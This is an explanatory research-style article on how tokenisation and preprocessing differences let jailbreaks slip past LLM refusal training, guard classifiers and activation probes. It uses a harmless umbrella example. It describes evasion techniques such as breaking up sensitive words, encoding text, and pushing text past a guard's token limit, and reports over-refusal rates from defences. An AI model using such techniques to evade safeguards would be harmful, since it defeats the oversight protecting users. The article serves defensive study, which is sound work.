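# Tokenisation and preprocessing gaps in language model safeguards, and how to close them

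## How a prompt becomes tokens, and which safeguards read it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. Developers often add separate programs that inspect, and can block, what a user sends or what the model writes back. Both the training to decline requests and these separate programs are called safeguards or guardrails.

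Software converts each message into a sequence of numbers, in several steps, before the model or its safeguards process it. A safeguard may have its own version of those steps, and some attacks succeed because the safeguard and the model receive different forms of the same message. Others succeed even though both receive the same form, because the safeguard was never trained on input like it. To show where the safeguard and the model can differ, this section follows the harmless sentence "It is raining and my umbrella is at the café" through each step. Suppose a user sends it to an assistant whose operator has forbidden all discussion of umbrellas.

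### From bytes to chunks of text

A server receives the sentence as 46 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Decoding software turns the bytes into 45 code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. The counts differ by one because UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter and two for é, whose code point is 233. Version 13.0 of Unicode specified 143,859 code points, according to the survey *Between words and characters* (2021), and later versions have added more. Unicode also allows some characters to be written in more than one way. The é can arrive as a plain e followed by a separate accent, which looks the same on screen but brings the sentence to 46 code points and 47 bytes.

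The tokeniser, the program that turns text into the units a model reads, may then normalise the text. Strictly, normalisation means mapping different character sequences that stand for the same text to one standard form, but tokeniser documentation also uses the word for cruder changes. *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, a chapter of an online course from Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used Transformers library, shows the tokeniser for BERT, an older Google model, putting a greeting into lower case and stripping its accents. The same rule would turn the example sentence into "it is raining and my umbrella is at the cafe." Other tokenisers leave the text alone. Hugging Face's *Components* describes the normaliser as optional, and its *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) notes that the tokeniser for Meta's Llama models has none.

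Next, a pre-tokeniser splits the text into rough chunks, usually words, and this step also varies between models. If a sentence contains a double space, BERT's pre-tokeniser discards the extra space, while GPT-2's keeps it as a separate chunk (GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model). The pre-tokeniser of T5, another Google model, also discards the extra space, but it leaves punctuation attached to the preceding word, so "café." would stay in one piece, including the full stop. These differences are trivial in everyday use, but they matter when two programs have to judge the same message.

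### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models cut the chunks into tokens by byte-pair encoding (BPE). A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a word or a piece of one. BPE began as a data compression method. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to text because translation systems of the time had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and struggled with any word outside them. Their version starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new piece, and repeats. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the number of merges is the only setting to choose.

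Take a toy training text that contains "rain" six times, "sing" three times, "king" twice and "rat" twice, with a starting vocabulary of all single letters and punctuation marks. The first four merges are these:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + n | 11 | in |
| 2 | r + a | 8 | ra |
| 3 | ra + in | 6 | rain |
| 4 | in + g | 5 | ing |

To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "raining" never occurs in the toy text, but the rules handle it:

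- start: r · a · i · n · i · n · g
- after merge 1: r · a · in · in · g
- after merge 2: ra · in · in · g
- after merge 3: rain · in · g
- after merge 4: rain · ing

The word "raining" therefore becomes two sensible tokens, "rain" and "ing". With a hyphen inserted, as in "rai-ning", merge 1 produces one "in" instead of two, merge 3 has nothing to join, and the result is the five tokens ra · i · - · n · ing. A person still sees the same word with a stray mark in it, but the model receives a sequence that shares only "ing" with the original, so whatever it learned about the token "rain" no longer applies directly.

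Real tokenisers work on the same principle at a much larger scale. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) lists vocabularies of roughly 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.2, 151,000 for Qwen 3, 200,000 for GPT-4o and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Many tokenisers merge raw bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any input, one byte at a time if necessary. A token can therefore be smaller than a character. In one example from the paper, GPT-2's tokeniser needs six tokens for a Chinese phrase of three characters.

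Two other methods are common, especially in older models. WordPiece, which BERT uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging pairs, but it favours those that make the training text more probable under a simple language model, rather than those that are most frequent. To encode a word, it takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest. Unigram, which *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) compares with BPE, starts with far too many pieces, gives each a probability, and removes the least useful until the vocabulary is small enough. It then divides a text in the most probable way. Two tokenisers can therefore put the boundaries in different places even when their vocabularies largely overlap.

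A model depends on the tokeniser it was trained with. *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (2020) states that nobody can alter a pretrained model's vocabulary. Researchers have since developed ways to prune or replace vocabularies after training, but these take extra work. An operator who buys a model and a safeguard off the shelf gets two tokenisers and has to work with both.

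### One text, many token sequences

The toy vocabulary can spell "raining" in more ways than one. The first four letters divide in five ways (rain; ra·in; ra·i·n; r·a·in; r·a·i·n) and the last three in three ways, which gives fifteen token sequences for a single word. BPE always produces the same one, rain·ing. That is the canonical tokenisation: the one sequence that a tokeniser produces for a given text, out of the many that spell it. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the definition this way. For a string *x*, the set of valid tokenisations is

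T(*x*) = { *t* : decode(*t*) = *x* },

where decode joins the tokens back into text. The canonical tokenisation is the member of T(*x*) that the tokeniser returns, and every other member is non-canonical. The set grows exponentially with the length of the text.

Two studies suggest that models read non-canonical tokenisations, such as the other fourteen spellings of "raining", fairly well, although they see almost none in training. The loss in performance depends on the model and the language. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave three models randomly chosen non-canonical tokenisations of the questions in 20 English-language benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Even when every character was its own token, the three kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Ghosh and Jyothi then tested random tokenisation across 27 languages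 and six tasks. Gemma-3-12B lost on average 9.9% of its normal score and Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.7%, more than in the first study. The two studies use different tasks, and only the Llama model appears in both, so their figures can't be compared exactly.

Someone typing into a chat window cannot choose a non-canonical tokenisation, because the tokeniser on the server always returns the canonical one. Choosing the tokens directly requires access to the model's raw input, as with models whose weights anyone can download. A chat user can still change the text, as with the hyphen above, and get the canonical tokenisation of a slightly different string. Both methods split familiar words into pieces that are unfamiliar to the model.

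### The chat template and the model

A conversational model receives the user's message inside a fixed layout, the chat template, in which special markers show where the operator's instructions end, where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. Hugging Face's library inserts these markers into the text before tokenising, and the tokeniser then maps each one to a reserved number. If the developer turns on truncation, the library also cuts inputs that are too long to the model's maximum length.

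The prompt finally enters the model as a list of integers. For SmolLM3-3B, a small model, "Hello world" becomes 9906 and 1917, where 1917 stands for " world" with its leading space. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each integer in its embedding table, then passes the vectors through its layers, each of which updates every vector using information from other tokens. These intermediate vectors, one per token at each layer, are called activations or hidden states. From those at the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

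Preprocessing is everything done to the input before a model reads it. For typed text, that means the steps above. For documents and images, it also includes text extraction, optical character recognition and scaling.

### Four safeguards and what each one reads

Refusal training teaches the protected model itself to decline. No second program reads the prompt, so the tokens that would produce an answer about umbrellas are the same tokens that should trigger the refusal. Refusal training is also the safeguard that developers trust least on its own. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), justifies adding monitors on the grounds that current training does not make models reject harmful requests robustly enough.

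An input classifier is a separate guard model that assesses the prompt before the protected model answers it. It has its own preprocessing for the user's text. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that pairs a target model with Meta's Llama Guard 3. If *x* is the user's prompt, the target receives T₁(*x*) and the guard receives T₂(*x*), where T₁ and T₂ are different templates and T₂ wraps the prompt in instructions for a safety assessment. Each model also has its own embedding table, so *x* is all that the two are certain to share.

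How differently a guard and the model it protects split a prompt into tokens depends on which model the guard was built from. *AprielGuard* (2025) compares several guards, including Llama Guard 4, which is built on a Llama 4 model, and Qwen3Guard, which is built on Qwen3. An operator who puts a Qwen guard in front of a Llama model is therefore using two unrelated vocabularies. Choosing both from the same supplier does not guarantee a shared vocabulary. The official page for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a small detector of malicious prompts, lists it under DeBERTa-v2, a different type of model from the Llama family.

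An output classifier judges what the protected model has written. Some read the reply alone, and others read it together with the prompt. Having both helps. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a prompt that a guard passes as safe when given only the prompt, but flags when also given the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses the term "exchange classifier" for a guard that judges the output in the context of its input. In the umbrella case, a reply that recommends "the folding kind, with a wooden handle" is innocuous by itself but plainly a violation when read with the question.

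An activation probe does not read text at all. It is a small classifier that takes the protected model's hidden states as its input. The simplest kind, in the notation of Kramár and colleagues, has a single list of learned weights *w*. For a prompt of *n* tokens with hidden states *x*₁ to *x*ₙ at some middle layer, it computes

score = (1/*n*) · Σ *w*ᵀ*x*ⱼ

and raises a flag if the score, after the addition of a constant and conversion to a value between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold. The model has to compute the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds very little cost. Google has used what it learned from these experiments to put probes for cyber misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini. For tokenisation, what matters is that a probe has no tokeniser of its own. It inherits the protected model's reading of the input, oddities included.

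### Attacks, and how to count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets around a model's safeguards to obtain something they should withhold. Prompt injection is a different problem, though the two overlap in practice. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* defines it as inputs that exploit the mixing of untrusted material with the rest of the model's context to make the model follow unintended instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to talk about umbrellas instead. The attack then comes from the page, not the user.

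Either kind of attack can use text that no person would write. An optimised suffix is a string, found by automated search, that is appended to a request to make a model comply. It often looks like gibberish. Zou and colleagues published the first widely known examples in 2023. Encoded text is text rewritten in a reversible form that a model may be able to read, such as Base64 (which represents data with 64 printable characters) or a Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter along the alphabet). Encoding changes how text is split into tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan took a 613-character passage that GPT-4o's tokeniser splits into 128 tokens and shifted its letters by three places. The passage stayed the same length but took 294 tokens, because the tokeniser's merges fit common English letter sequences, which the cipher replaces.

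Three rates recur in the evidence on defences, and each depends on its denominator. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour, but studies define an attempt differently. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, test 200 harmful requests with up to 200 variations of each, and count a request as broken if any variation works. A rate of 50% would then mean that 100 requests were broken, not that half of 40,000 messages succeeded. The rate also depends on who decides whether a reply is harmful. When three judges scored the same replies in that study, the rate for a given model varied by up to 18 percentage points, although the ranking of the models stayed the same.

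The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests by the system as a whole, whichever safeguard caused it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from real traffic, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that its successor flags 0.05% of traffic. At those rates, a million conversations would have 3,800 interruptions under the earlier system and 500 under the successor. Neither figure is strictly a false positive rate, because the denominator is all traffic and some of the flagged conversations may have been harmful. If harmful requests are as rare as one would guess, this makes little difference to how many interruptions ordinary users notice.

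### Pipeline mismatch and training gap

A pipeline mismatch occurs when a safeguard and the model it protects receive different versions of the same input, or interpret it differently. For example, the detector in Meta's *Prompt Guard* reads at most 512 tokens, so Meta advises developers to split longer prompts and scan the segments in parallel. If the software truncates the prompt instead, text past the limit reaches the model but not the guard, and more training can't help the guard detect text it never receives.

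Mismatches can be much smaller than that. Suppose the guard lowercases text and the model doesn't, and both use the toy merges from earlier. "Raining" becomes rain·ing for the guard and R·a·in·ing for the model. This mismatch is probably harmless, because the guard gets the cleaner version. Mismatches are a problem when the guard's version loses something the model's version keeps, or when the guard receives a familiar word in fragments and the model receives it whole.

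In a training gap, the safeguard and the model read the same tokens, but the safeguard has not been trained to judge them. Refusal training can fail only in this way, at least for typed text, because it has no separate input. Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. A model trained only on such data could work out what "umb-rella" means but would not have been trained to refuse harmful requests written that way. Developers' private training data may be different. Activation probes can also have a training gap. They read the protected model's own hidden states, which are computed from the same tokens, but Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones.

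Failures on encoded text are harder to classify. The guard and the model may receive identical characters, which points to a training gap, and Zychlinski and Kainan suggest that guards fail because their training data differed from the model's. But a guard is often much smaller than the model it protects, and may be unable to read Base64 however its developers train it. In that case the guard and the model effectively interpret different messages, and the remedy is to decode the text before it reaches the guard.

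A defender can usually tell which failure occurred by recording what each component received for the same message. If the guard's copy is shorter than the model's, or altered in a way that matters, the fix is an engineering change and needs no new training data. If the copies match, the guard needs different training or a second judge alongside it. The record should include the tokens as well as the text, because two tokenisers can split the same characters differently, and a log of only the decoded text would not show the difference.

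## Why altered spelling weakens refusals, and how far retraining repairs them

Refusal training can fail on a prompt that the model understands well enough to answer. In one common case, someone breaks up or misspells words in a harmful request and the model complies. Li and colleagues propose an explanation. A space inside "umbrella" makes the tokeniser produce pieces that seldom stand for umbrellas. The model can often still work out the word, because pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, used general text that included plenty of messy writing. Refusal training came later and used clean text, so the pieces don't trigger a refusal.

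This account was tested on five open models with four to eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. There is good evidence that breaking up sensitive words weakens refusals. The evidence for the cause is weaker, partly because supplying the missing training data did not cleanly fix the problem.

### The logit gap

A refusal usually opens with a word such as "Sorry" or "I", and a compliant answer with "Sure" or "Here". Li and colleagues use this to measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing before it has written anything. For every possible next token, a model computes a logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. The logit gap compares two of these scores at the first position of the reply:

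gap = max logit(*r*) − max logit(*a*), for *r* in R and *a* in A.

R is a short list of refusal openings (I, Sorry, As, No, Unfortunately, cannot) and A is a list of compliant ones (Sure, Okay, Here, Step). A positive gap means the best refusal token outscores the best compliant token.

Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse questions about umbrellas. The hypothetical scores below are for the same question written with normal spelling and then with "umbrella" split into pieces.

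| First token of the reply | Normal spelling | Broken spelling |
|---|---|---|
| I | 22 | 15 |
| Sorry | 20 | 14 |
| Sure | 13 | 16 |
| Here | 11 | 14 |
| **Logit gap** | 22 − 13 = **+9** | 15 − 16 = **−1** |

Probabilities are proportional to *e* raised to the logit, so a gap of 9 makes "I" about 8,100 (*e*⁹) times as probable as "Sure". At a gap of −1, "Sure" is 2.7 times as probable as "I". The refusal scores in the second column are still high, but they are no longer the highest.

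The measure is crude, since "I" can also open an answer ("I like the folding kind"). Li and colleagues checked it against how four of the models responded to 100 harmful prompts each. The models refused none of the prompts with a negative gap and 94% of those with a gap above 20. In a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered prompt, the refused prompt had the larger gap 84% of the time across all four models, where chance would give 50%. The figure ranged from 98% for Llama to 66% for Qwen-2.5, so the gap is a weak guide to Qwen-2.5's behaviour.

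### What broken words do to a refusal

With normal spelling, the gap was positive on 238 of 250 prompts (50 for each of the five models) from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing. Li and colleagues then used an automated search to choose where to add spaces inside words, and the gap turned negative on 209 of the 238. The rate ranged from 80% for Llama to 100% for Gemma. Because the search was designed to produce this result, these rates show what a determined attacker could do to the first token, not what ordinary typing errors would do. On Qwen-3-4B, random spacing flipped 29% of refusals, compared with 86% for the search.

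A flipped first token often did not lead to a harmful reply. An automated judge, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, classified 167 replies from four models whose gap had turned negative. Of these, 30 fulfilled the harmful request, 50 did so partially and with significant caveats, and 87 did neither. The paper's headline figure, that 48% of flips produced harmful output, combines the first two groups, while full compliance was 18%. The combined figure ranged from 29% for Qwen-3-4B to 65% for Mistral. The 87 harmless replies include late refusals, deflections, general remarks and answers to some other question, so part of the apparent safety may come from models misreading the broken words.

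The effect of altered spelling depends on whether it splits the sensitive words. Li and colleagues replaced single letters throughout the prompts, making about 520,000 replacements across four models. Every replacement changed the token sequence, but only 13–25%, depending on the model, moved the gap by more than one point. Those replacements tended to fall in words that Gemini had separately labelled as safety-critical. In the umbrella example, changing a letter in "umbrella" would matter much more than changing one in "please".

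Two further comparisons support this. The first, run only on Qwen-3-4B, used eight kinds of Unicode change that add tokens next to a sensitive word but leave the word whole. These changes moved the gap by 0.48 points on average, compared with 1.07 for inserted spaces. The second altered one word per prompt, either a sensitive word or a neutral one, with up to 200 attempts per prompt. When success meant a reply without typical refusal wording, altering the sensitive word succeeded more often on all six models tested (the usual five plus the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B). On Llama, it succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the neutral word. When success meant a reply that Gemini judged harmful, the advantage remained on only four models. Mistral showed no difference, and Qwen-2.5-72B showed a slight difference in the other direction. The evidence for an effect on refusals therefore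 looks stronger than the evidence for an effect on harm.

### Is missing training data the cause?

Li and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that pretraining causes the weakening. Unusual tokens have weaker associations than common ones, so any signal that depends on them might fade, whatever the refusal training contained. The researchers measured the logit gap on three base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. The average gap was between +1.6 and +2.6, compared with +9.0 to +15.7 in the assistant versions of the same models. The base models had little refusal signal to lose, so the signal that fragmentation damages must come from the later training.

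This narrows the rival explanation but does not eliminate it. Refusal training could create the signal, and the signal could still fail because the model understands the fragments poorly. Li and colleagues tested comprehension by asking each model to complete a sentence stating what a broken-up word refers to, for 20 safety-related words. Qwen-2.5 recovered 60% of them, Llama 45%, Mistral 40%, Qwen-3 35% and Gemma 30%. The models can read some broken words, but four of the five failed on more than half, so poor comprehension remains a possible cause. A full request gives more context than a lone word, so these rates may understate what a model can work out in practice.

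The direct evidence about training data comes from the scan of 30,000 public safety-training examples, which found no deliberately fragmented prompts. To test the scanner, Li and colleagues also ran it on prompts they had altered themselves. It caught at least 99% of those with digits in place of letters or with erratic capitals, and all of those with ten added spaces, but only 30% of those with three added spaces. Heavily fragmented prompts therefore seem to be absent from these datasets, but the scan could have missed lightly fragmented ones.

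They also looked for where in the models the refusal gets lost. Most of a model's layers push the first token towards compliance, and a few layers in the last 30% or so push hard enough towards refusal to outweigh them. In Qwen-3-4B, one layer near the end contributed 53 points. A second experiment ran the broken prompt but replaced the model's activations at one layer with those from the clean prompt, to see how much of the gap this restored. In four of the five models, the layer that restored most came before the late refusal layers. The refusal appears in those late layers, but the fragments seem to start doing damage well before them. The exact layers are uncertain, with only 20 prompts per model and margins of 16 to 21 percentage points.

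### Retraining on broken prompts

If altered spelling weakens refusals only because the training data lacks examples of it, adding those examples should fix the problem. Li and colleagues tested this on 68 combinations of model, training method, training-set size and data, which required training 55 separate models. In the most direct test, they rewrote half of the harmful training prompts with the same kinds of alteration the attack uses and paired them with refusals.

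The grid compares two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given reply, here a refusal. Direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, uses two replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Both methods were applied with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on. For a weight matrix *W*, the model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. At the study's rank of 16, the add-on to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

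The table gives results for the training sets that included broken prompts, at the largest standard size. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate on 200 harmful requests, with up to 200 variations of each. The second is over-refusal on 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones. For example, if a model must not discuss umbrellas, "What is an umbrella organisation?" would be such a question.

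| Model | No extra training | Preference training | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% / 7.2% | 35.5% / 7.2% | 6.0% / 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% / 11.2% | 28.0% / 10.8% | 30.5% / 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% / 4.4% | 11.0% / 3.6% | 8.5% / 32.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% / 8.0% | 11.0% / 8.0% | 7.5% / 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% / 6.0% | 18.0% / 5.6% | 1.5% / 66.8% |

Preference training did not affect over-refusal, but it gave no dependable protection. Its best result, a drop in attack success from 35% to 28% on Mistral, proved inconsistent when Li and colleagues repeated the training four times on a smaller set of 438 pairs, changing only the random seed. Attack success rates were 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%. The average is an improvement, but an operator who trained once could have got a model slightly worse than the original. More data did not help Llama or Qwen-2.5.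 The training sets for Qwen-3 and Gemma were small, so whether more data would help those models remains open.

Supervised training sharply reduced attack success on Llama and Gemma, but it made them refuse so many harmless prompts that few operators would accept the trade-off. Gemma refused 167 of the 250 harmless prompts after training, up from 15. A smaller training set weakened both effects. With 200 examples, Llama's attack success fell only to 29.5% and its over-refusal rose only to 8.4%. The table shows its results with 1,000 examples.

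To find out whether a model had learned to recognise altered harmful requests or just to refuse more, Li and colleagues repeated the spacing test on harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. If it had learned to recognise harmful requests, its correct refusals would become harder to overturn, while its mistaken ones would stay as easy to overturn as before. After supervised training on Gemma, the share of refusals that spacing could overturn fell from 100% to 6% on harmful prompts and from 100% to 13% on harmless ones. Mistral showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues count Llama, Mistral and Gemma as three families on which supervised training closed the gap, but the result for Mistral rests only on the spacing test. Its attack success rate under the broader attack fell by just 4.5 points, which is well within the disagreement between judges.

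Qwen-3 may be a partial exception. After supervised training, spacing overturned 55% of its correct refusals, down from 79%, but about as many of its mistaken ones as before. This is only weak evidence that selective repair is possible, because it comes from one training run on small samples and the attack success rate barely changed.

The refusals in the training data, or the amount of training on them, seem to be enough to cause over-refusal. Llama over-refused just as much after supervised training on clean prompts (67.6%) as after training on broken ones. According to the paper, only harmful prompts were broken up, so a model could also learn to treat odd spelling itself as a reason to refuse. A fairer attempt at repair would add broken harmless prompts with ordinary answers, which this grid did not include.

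A pilot run had the opposite problem. Models trained on the preferred replies in a public safety dataset refused only 8–17% of harmful prompts. The preferred reply in that dataset is the less harmful of two, so it is often a partial answer rather than a refusal. Anyone building training data from such sources needs to check the content of the preferred replies.

### Reasoning first, or filtering first

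Another approach is to let the model reason about the request before replying. When Li and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen-3-4B, the number of successful attacks fell from 11 to 3 out of 200 requests (5.5% to 1.5%). In its reasoning, the model typically wrote the broken word out in full before refusing. This fits the fragmentation account, because once "umbrella" appears whole in the model's own text, the model is again processing the kind of input its refusal training covered.

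The benefit did not carry over to every model. Llama and Mistral don't reason in this way by default, so Li and colleagues instructed them to analyse each of 50 altered requests before replying. Mistral's refusals rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%. Telling a model to think is evidently not equivalent to training it to reason. Even the good result for Qwen-3 rests on a difference of eight requests.

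A separate guard did better than any of the retrained models. Using Llama Guard 3 as an input filter cut attack success from 37% to 10% on Llama and from 35% to 7% on Mistral, while raising over-refusal by only 0.8 percentage points on each. A system prompt reminding Llama to behave responsibly cut attack success to 11% but raised over-refusal from 7.2% to 25.6%. The guard's main drawback is that it adds a second model of eight billion parameters.

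It is unclear why the guard copes so well, since it is also a language model with its own tokeniser and fragmentation ought to affect it too. Judging a prompt as harmful may require less than refusing it at the first token, but the experiment does not show whether this is the reason. Its variations were also random, so the remaining 7–10% could grow if an attacker tailored prompts to the guard. Li and colleagues tried two other defences that need no training, with mixed results. Cleaning up the input reversed digit swaps and odd capitals far better than inserted spaces. SmoothLLM, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the prompt, looked good or bad depending on the denominator used.

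### How far these results reach

All the retraining results come from models of four to eight billion parameters, one set of harmful requests and one small LoRA recipe. Larger models may read broken words better, which could help them refuse or help them comply. Training all the weights might also produce the selective repair that the rank-16 adapter did not. The results show that a popular, low-compute retraining method is unreliable here, but they don't rule out retraining in general.

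The tests were also in English, and models may behave differently in other languages. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested models on derogatory speech in Bangla. Altered spacing cut their comprehension by 12.8 percentage points, to 76.2%, and reduced how often they produced the abusive words. But the replies were often nonsensical or broke off before reaching the abusive word, so the reduction did not show that the models were safer. English held up 11.3 points better under the same treatment. A team that measures only attack success in a less common language could therefore mistake poor comprehension for safety, so it should measure comprehension too.

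### Training on random segmentations

The grid changed the spelling of training prompts. Another approach keeps the spelling but varies the tokens, so "raining" may appear as rain·ing, ra·in·ing or r·a·in·ing. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether this makes models less sensitive to how text is split into tokens.

Their starting point was StochasTok, an existing method that takes the canonical tokenisation, picks a token at random, and splits it into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary. For a text of *m* tokens it attempts α·*m* splits, where α sets the amount of randomness. The toy vocabulary from the umbrella sentence shows how it works. "Raining" has two canonical tokens, so α = 0.5 means one split, which gives either ra·in·ing or rain·in·g with equal probability. At α = 1 there are two attempts, and four tokenisations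 contain exactly two extra splits. Their probabilities are unequal:

- ra·in·in·g: 1/3
- r·a·in·ing: 1/6
- ra·i·n·ing: 1/6
- rain·i·n·g: 1/6

In the remaining 1/6 of cases, the second attempt picks "g", which cannot be split, and leaves rain·in·g. The first tokenisation comes up twice as often as the others because two routes lead to it. StochasTok also cannot produce some tokenisations. For example, it cannot split "revolution" into re·vol·ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because it would have to produce one of them first. Steger and colleagues therefore devised alternatives, including Uniform-K, which makes every tokenisation at a chosen distance from the canonical one equally likely. In the toy example, each of the four would have a probability of 1/4.

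They fine-tuned a Llama model of about one billion parameters on simple word puzzles, such as which of four words ends in "o". After ordinary training, its accuracy was 94.0% with canonical tokens and 29.8 percentage points lower with random ones. After training with Uniform-K at α = 0.5, its accuracy was 96.2% with canonical tokens and 0.6 points lower with random ones. When a search chose the most damaging tokenisation for each question, accuracy fell to 6.1% with ordinary training and 69.6% with Uniform-K. The method adds no computation when the model is run, since the randomness occurs only in training.

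Steger and colleagues also derive a bound for a simplified one-layer model. If two tokenisations of a text differ in at most *k* tokens, the model's outputs differ by at most *C*·√*k*, where *C* depends on the size of the model's weights. The bound applies however the model was trained, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer random segmentation. But training can change how far apart the model places different tokenisations of the same word, and in their measurements random segmentation brought them closer together.

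Applying the method during pretraining more clearly harms performance on normally tokenised text. A 50-million-parameter model trained from scratch with α = 0.5 had a perplexity of 53.1 on such text, compared with 29.8 for a conventionally trained counterpart. (Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, so lower is better.) On randomly split text, its perplexity was 30.3, compared with 474.7 for the conventional model. The harm arises partly because the model also learns to produce unusual segmentations. Fine-tuning can avoid this by splitting only the input and keeping the target replies canonically tokenised.

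None of these experiments tested refusals, and there is reason to doubt that the results would carry over, because a chat user alters characters, not tokens. No segmentation of "umbrella" contains the hyphen in "umb-rella". The nearest available test uses the *TokSuite* benchmark (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), whose questions contain typing errors, unusual characters and other realistic changes to text. With normal tokenisation, the small model pretrained on random segmentations scored 36.2% overall, slightly below the conventional model's 37.5%. It did better on keyboard errors and historical spellings, and worse on contractions and abbreviations. The scores are low and noisy for a model this small, but they give no sign of a general gain on altered spelling.

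Random segmentation would still be easy to try in refusal training. The natural version would split both harmful and harmless prompts at random and keep the usual reply to each, so that unusual segmentation doesn't predict a refusal. This would cover direct manipulation of tokens, which matters mainly for models whose weights are public. Covering prompts typed into a chat window would also require training on altered spellings.

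### Byte-level models

A more radical option is to drop the learned vocabulary. A byte-level model reads text as a sequence of bytes, each with one of 256 values, so "umbrella" is always eight bytes and "umb-rella" is the same eight with one added in the middle. Because the model has no merge rules, a changed spelling can't replace a familiar token with unfamiliar ones. The model also receives the spelling of every word directly, whereas a conventional model has to learn which letters each token contains.

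The main drawback of byte-level models is sequence length. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Bolmo* that byte sequences are on average at least four times as long as token sequences. Training on a fixed number of bytes therefore covers less text than training on the same number of tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenisers, each on 100 billion tokens, which amounted to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser.

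Newer designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes into patches inside the model. In Bolmo, a small network reads the bytes and a second component marks where each patch ends. The large main network processes one vector per patch, and another small network turns the result back into bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues made Bolmo by converting an existing model, Olmo 3 7B, using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. After conversion, the model's score rose from 56.0% to 75.1% on tests of character knowledge and from 39.5% to 40.7% on code. It fell from 55.3% to 48.9% in mathematics and slightly on general questions. They attribute much of the remaining loss to continued training in general rather than to the switch to bytes.

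Grouping bytes into patches brings back some of the dependence on token boundaries that working with bytes was supposed to remove. The first stage of conversion trains Bolmo's boundary component to copy the old tokeniser's boundaries, which it does with over 99% accuracy, and the model adds the old token embeddings to its byte embeddings. An extra space could still move a boundary and change which embedding applies. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues more generally that byte-level approaches move tokeniser design elsewhere rather than eliminate it. A defender who adopts such a model still has to test how it divides altered text.

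Byte-level models do seem to tolerate altered text better, though the size of the advantage varies:

- In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, the byte-level tokeniser was substantially more robust than the standard ones. So was TokenMonster, which has a learned vocabulary, so bytes are not the only route to robustness. All 14 models struggled with unusual Unicode formatting.
- *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested code-writing models with seven billion parameters. The byte-level one solved 26.2% of problems in their original form, fewer than the conventional model, and 18.7% under alteration, which was more. Changes to spaces and indentation produced the largest difference, with little effect on the byte-level model.
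- *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) reports that converted models gain some resistance to spelling changes that their source models lack. Its test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most natural of four continuations.
- On the same benchmark, *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports an average of 29.0% for a new design over clean and altered text, against 27.7% for a standard Transformer. Guessing would score 25%, so this adds very little.

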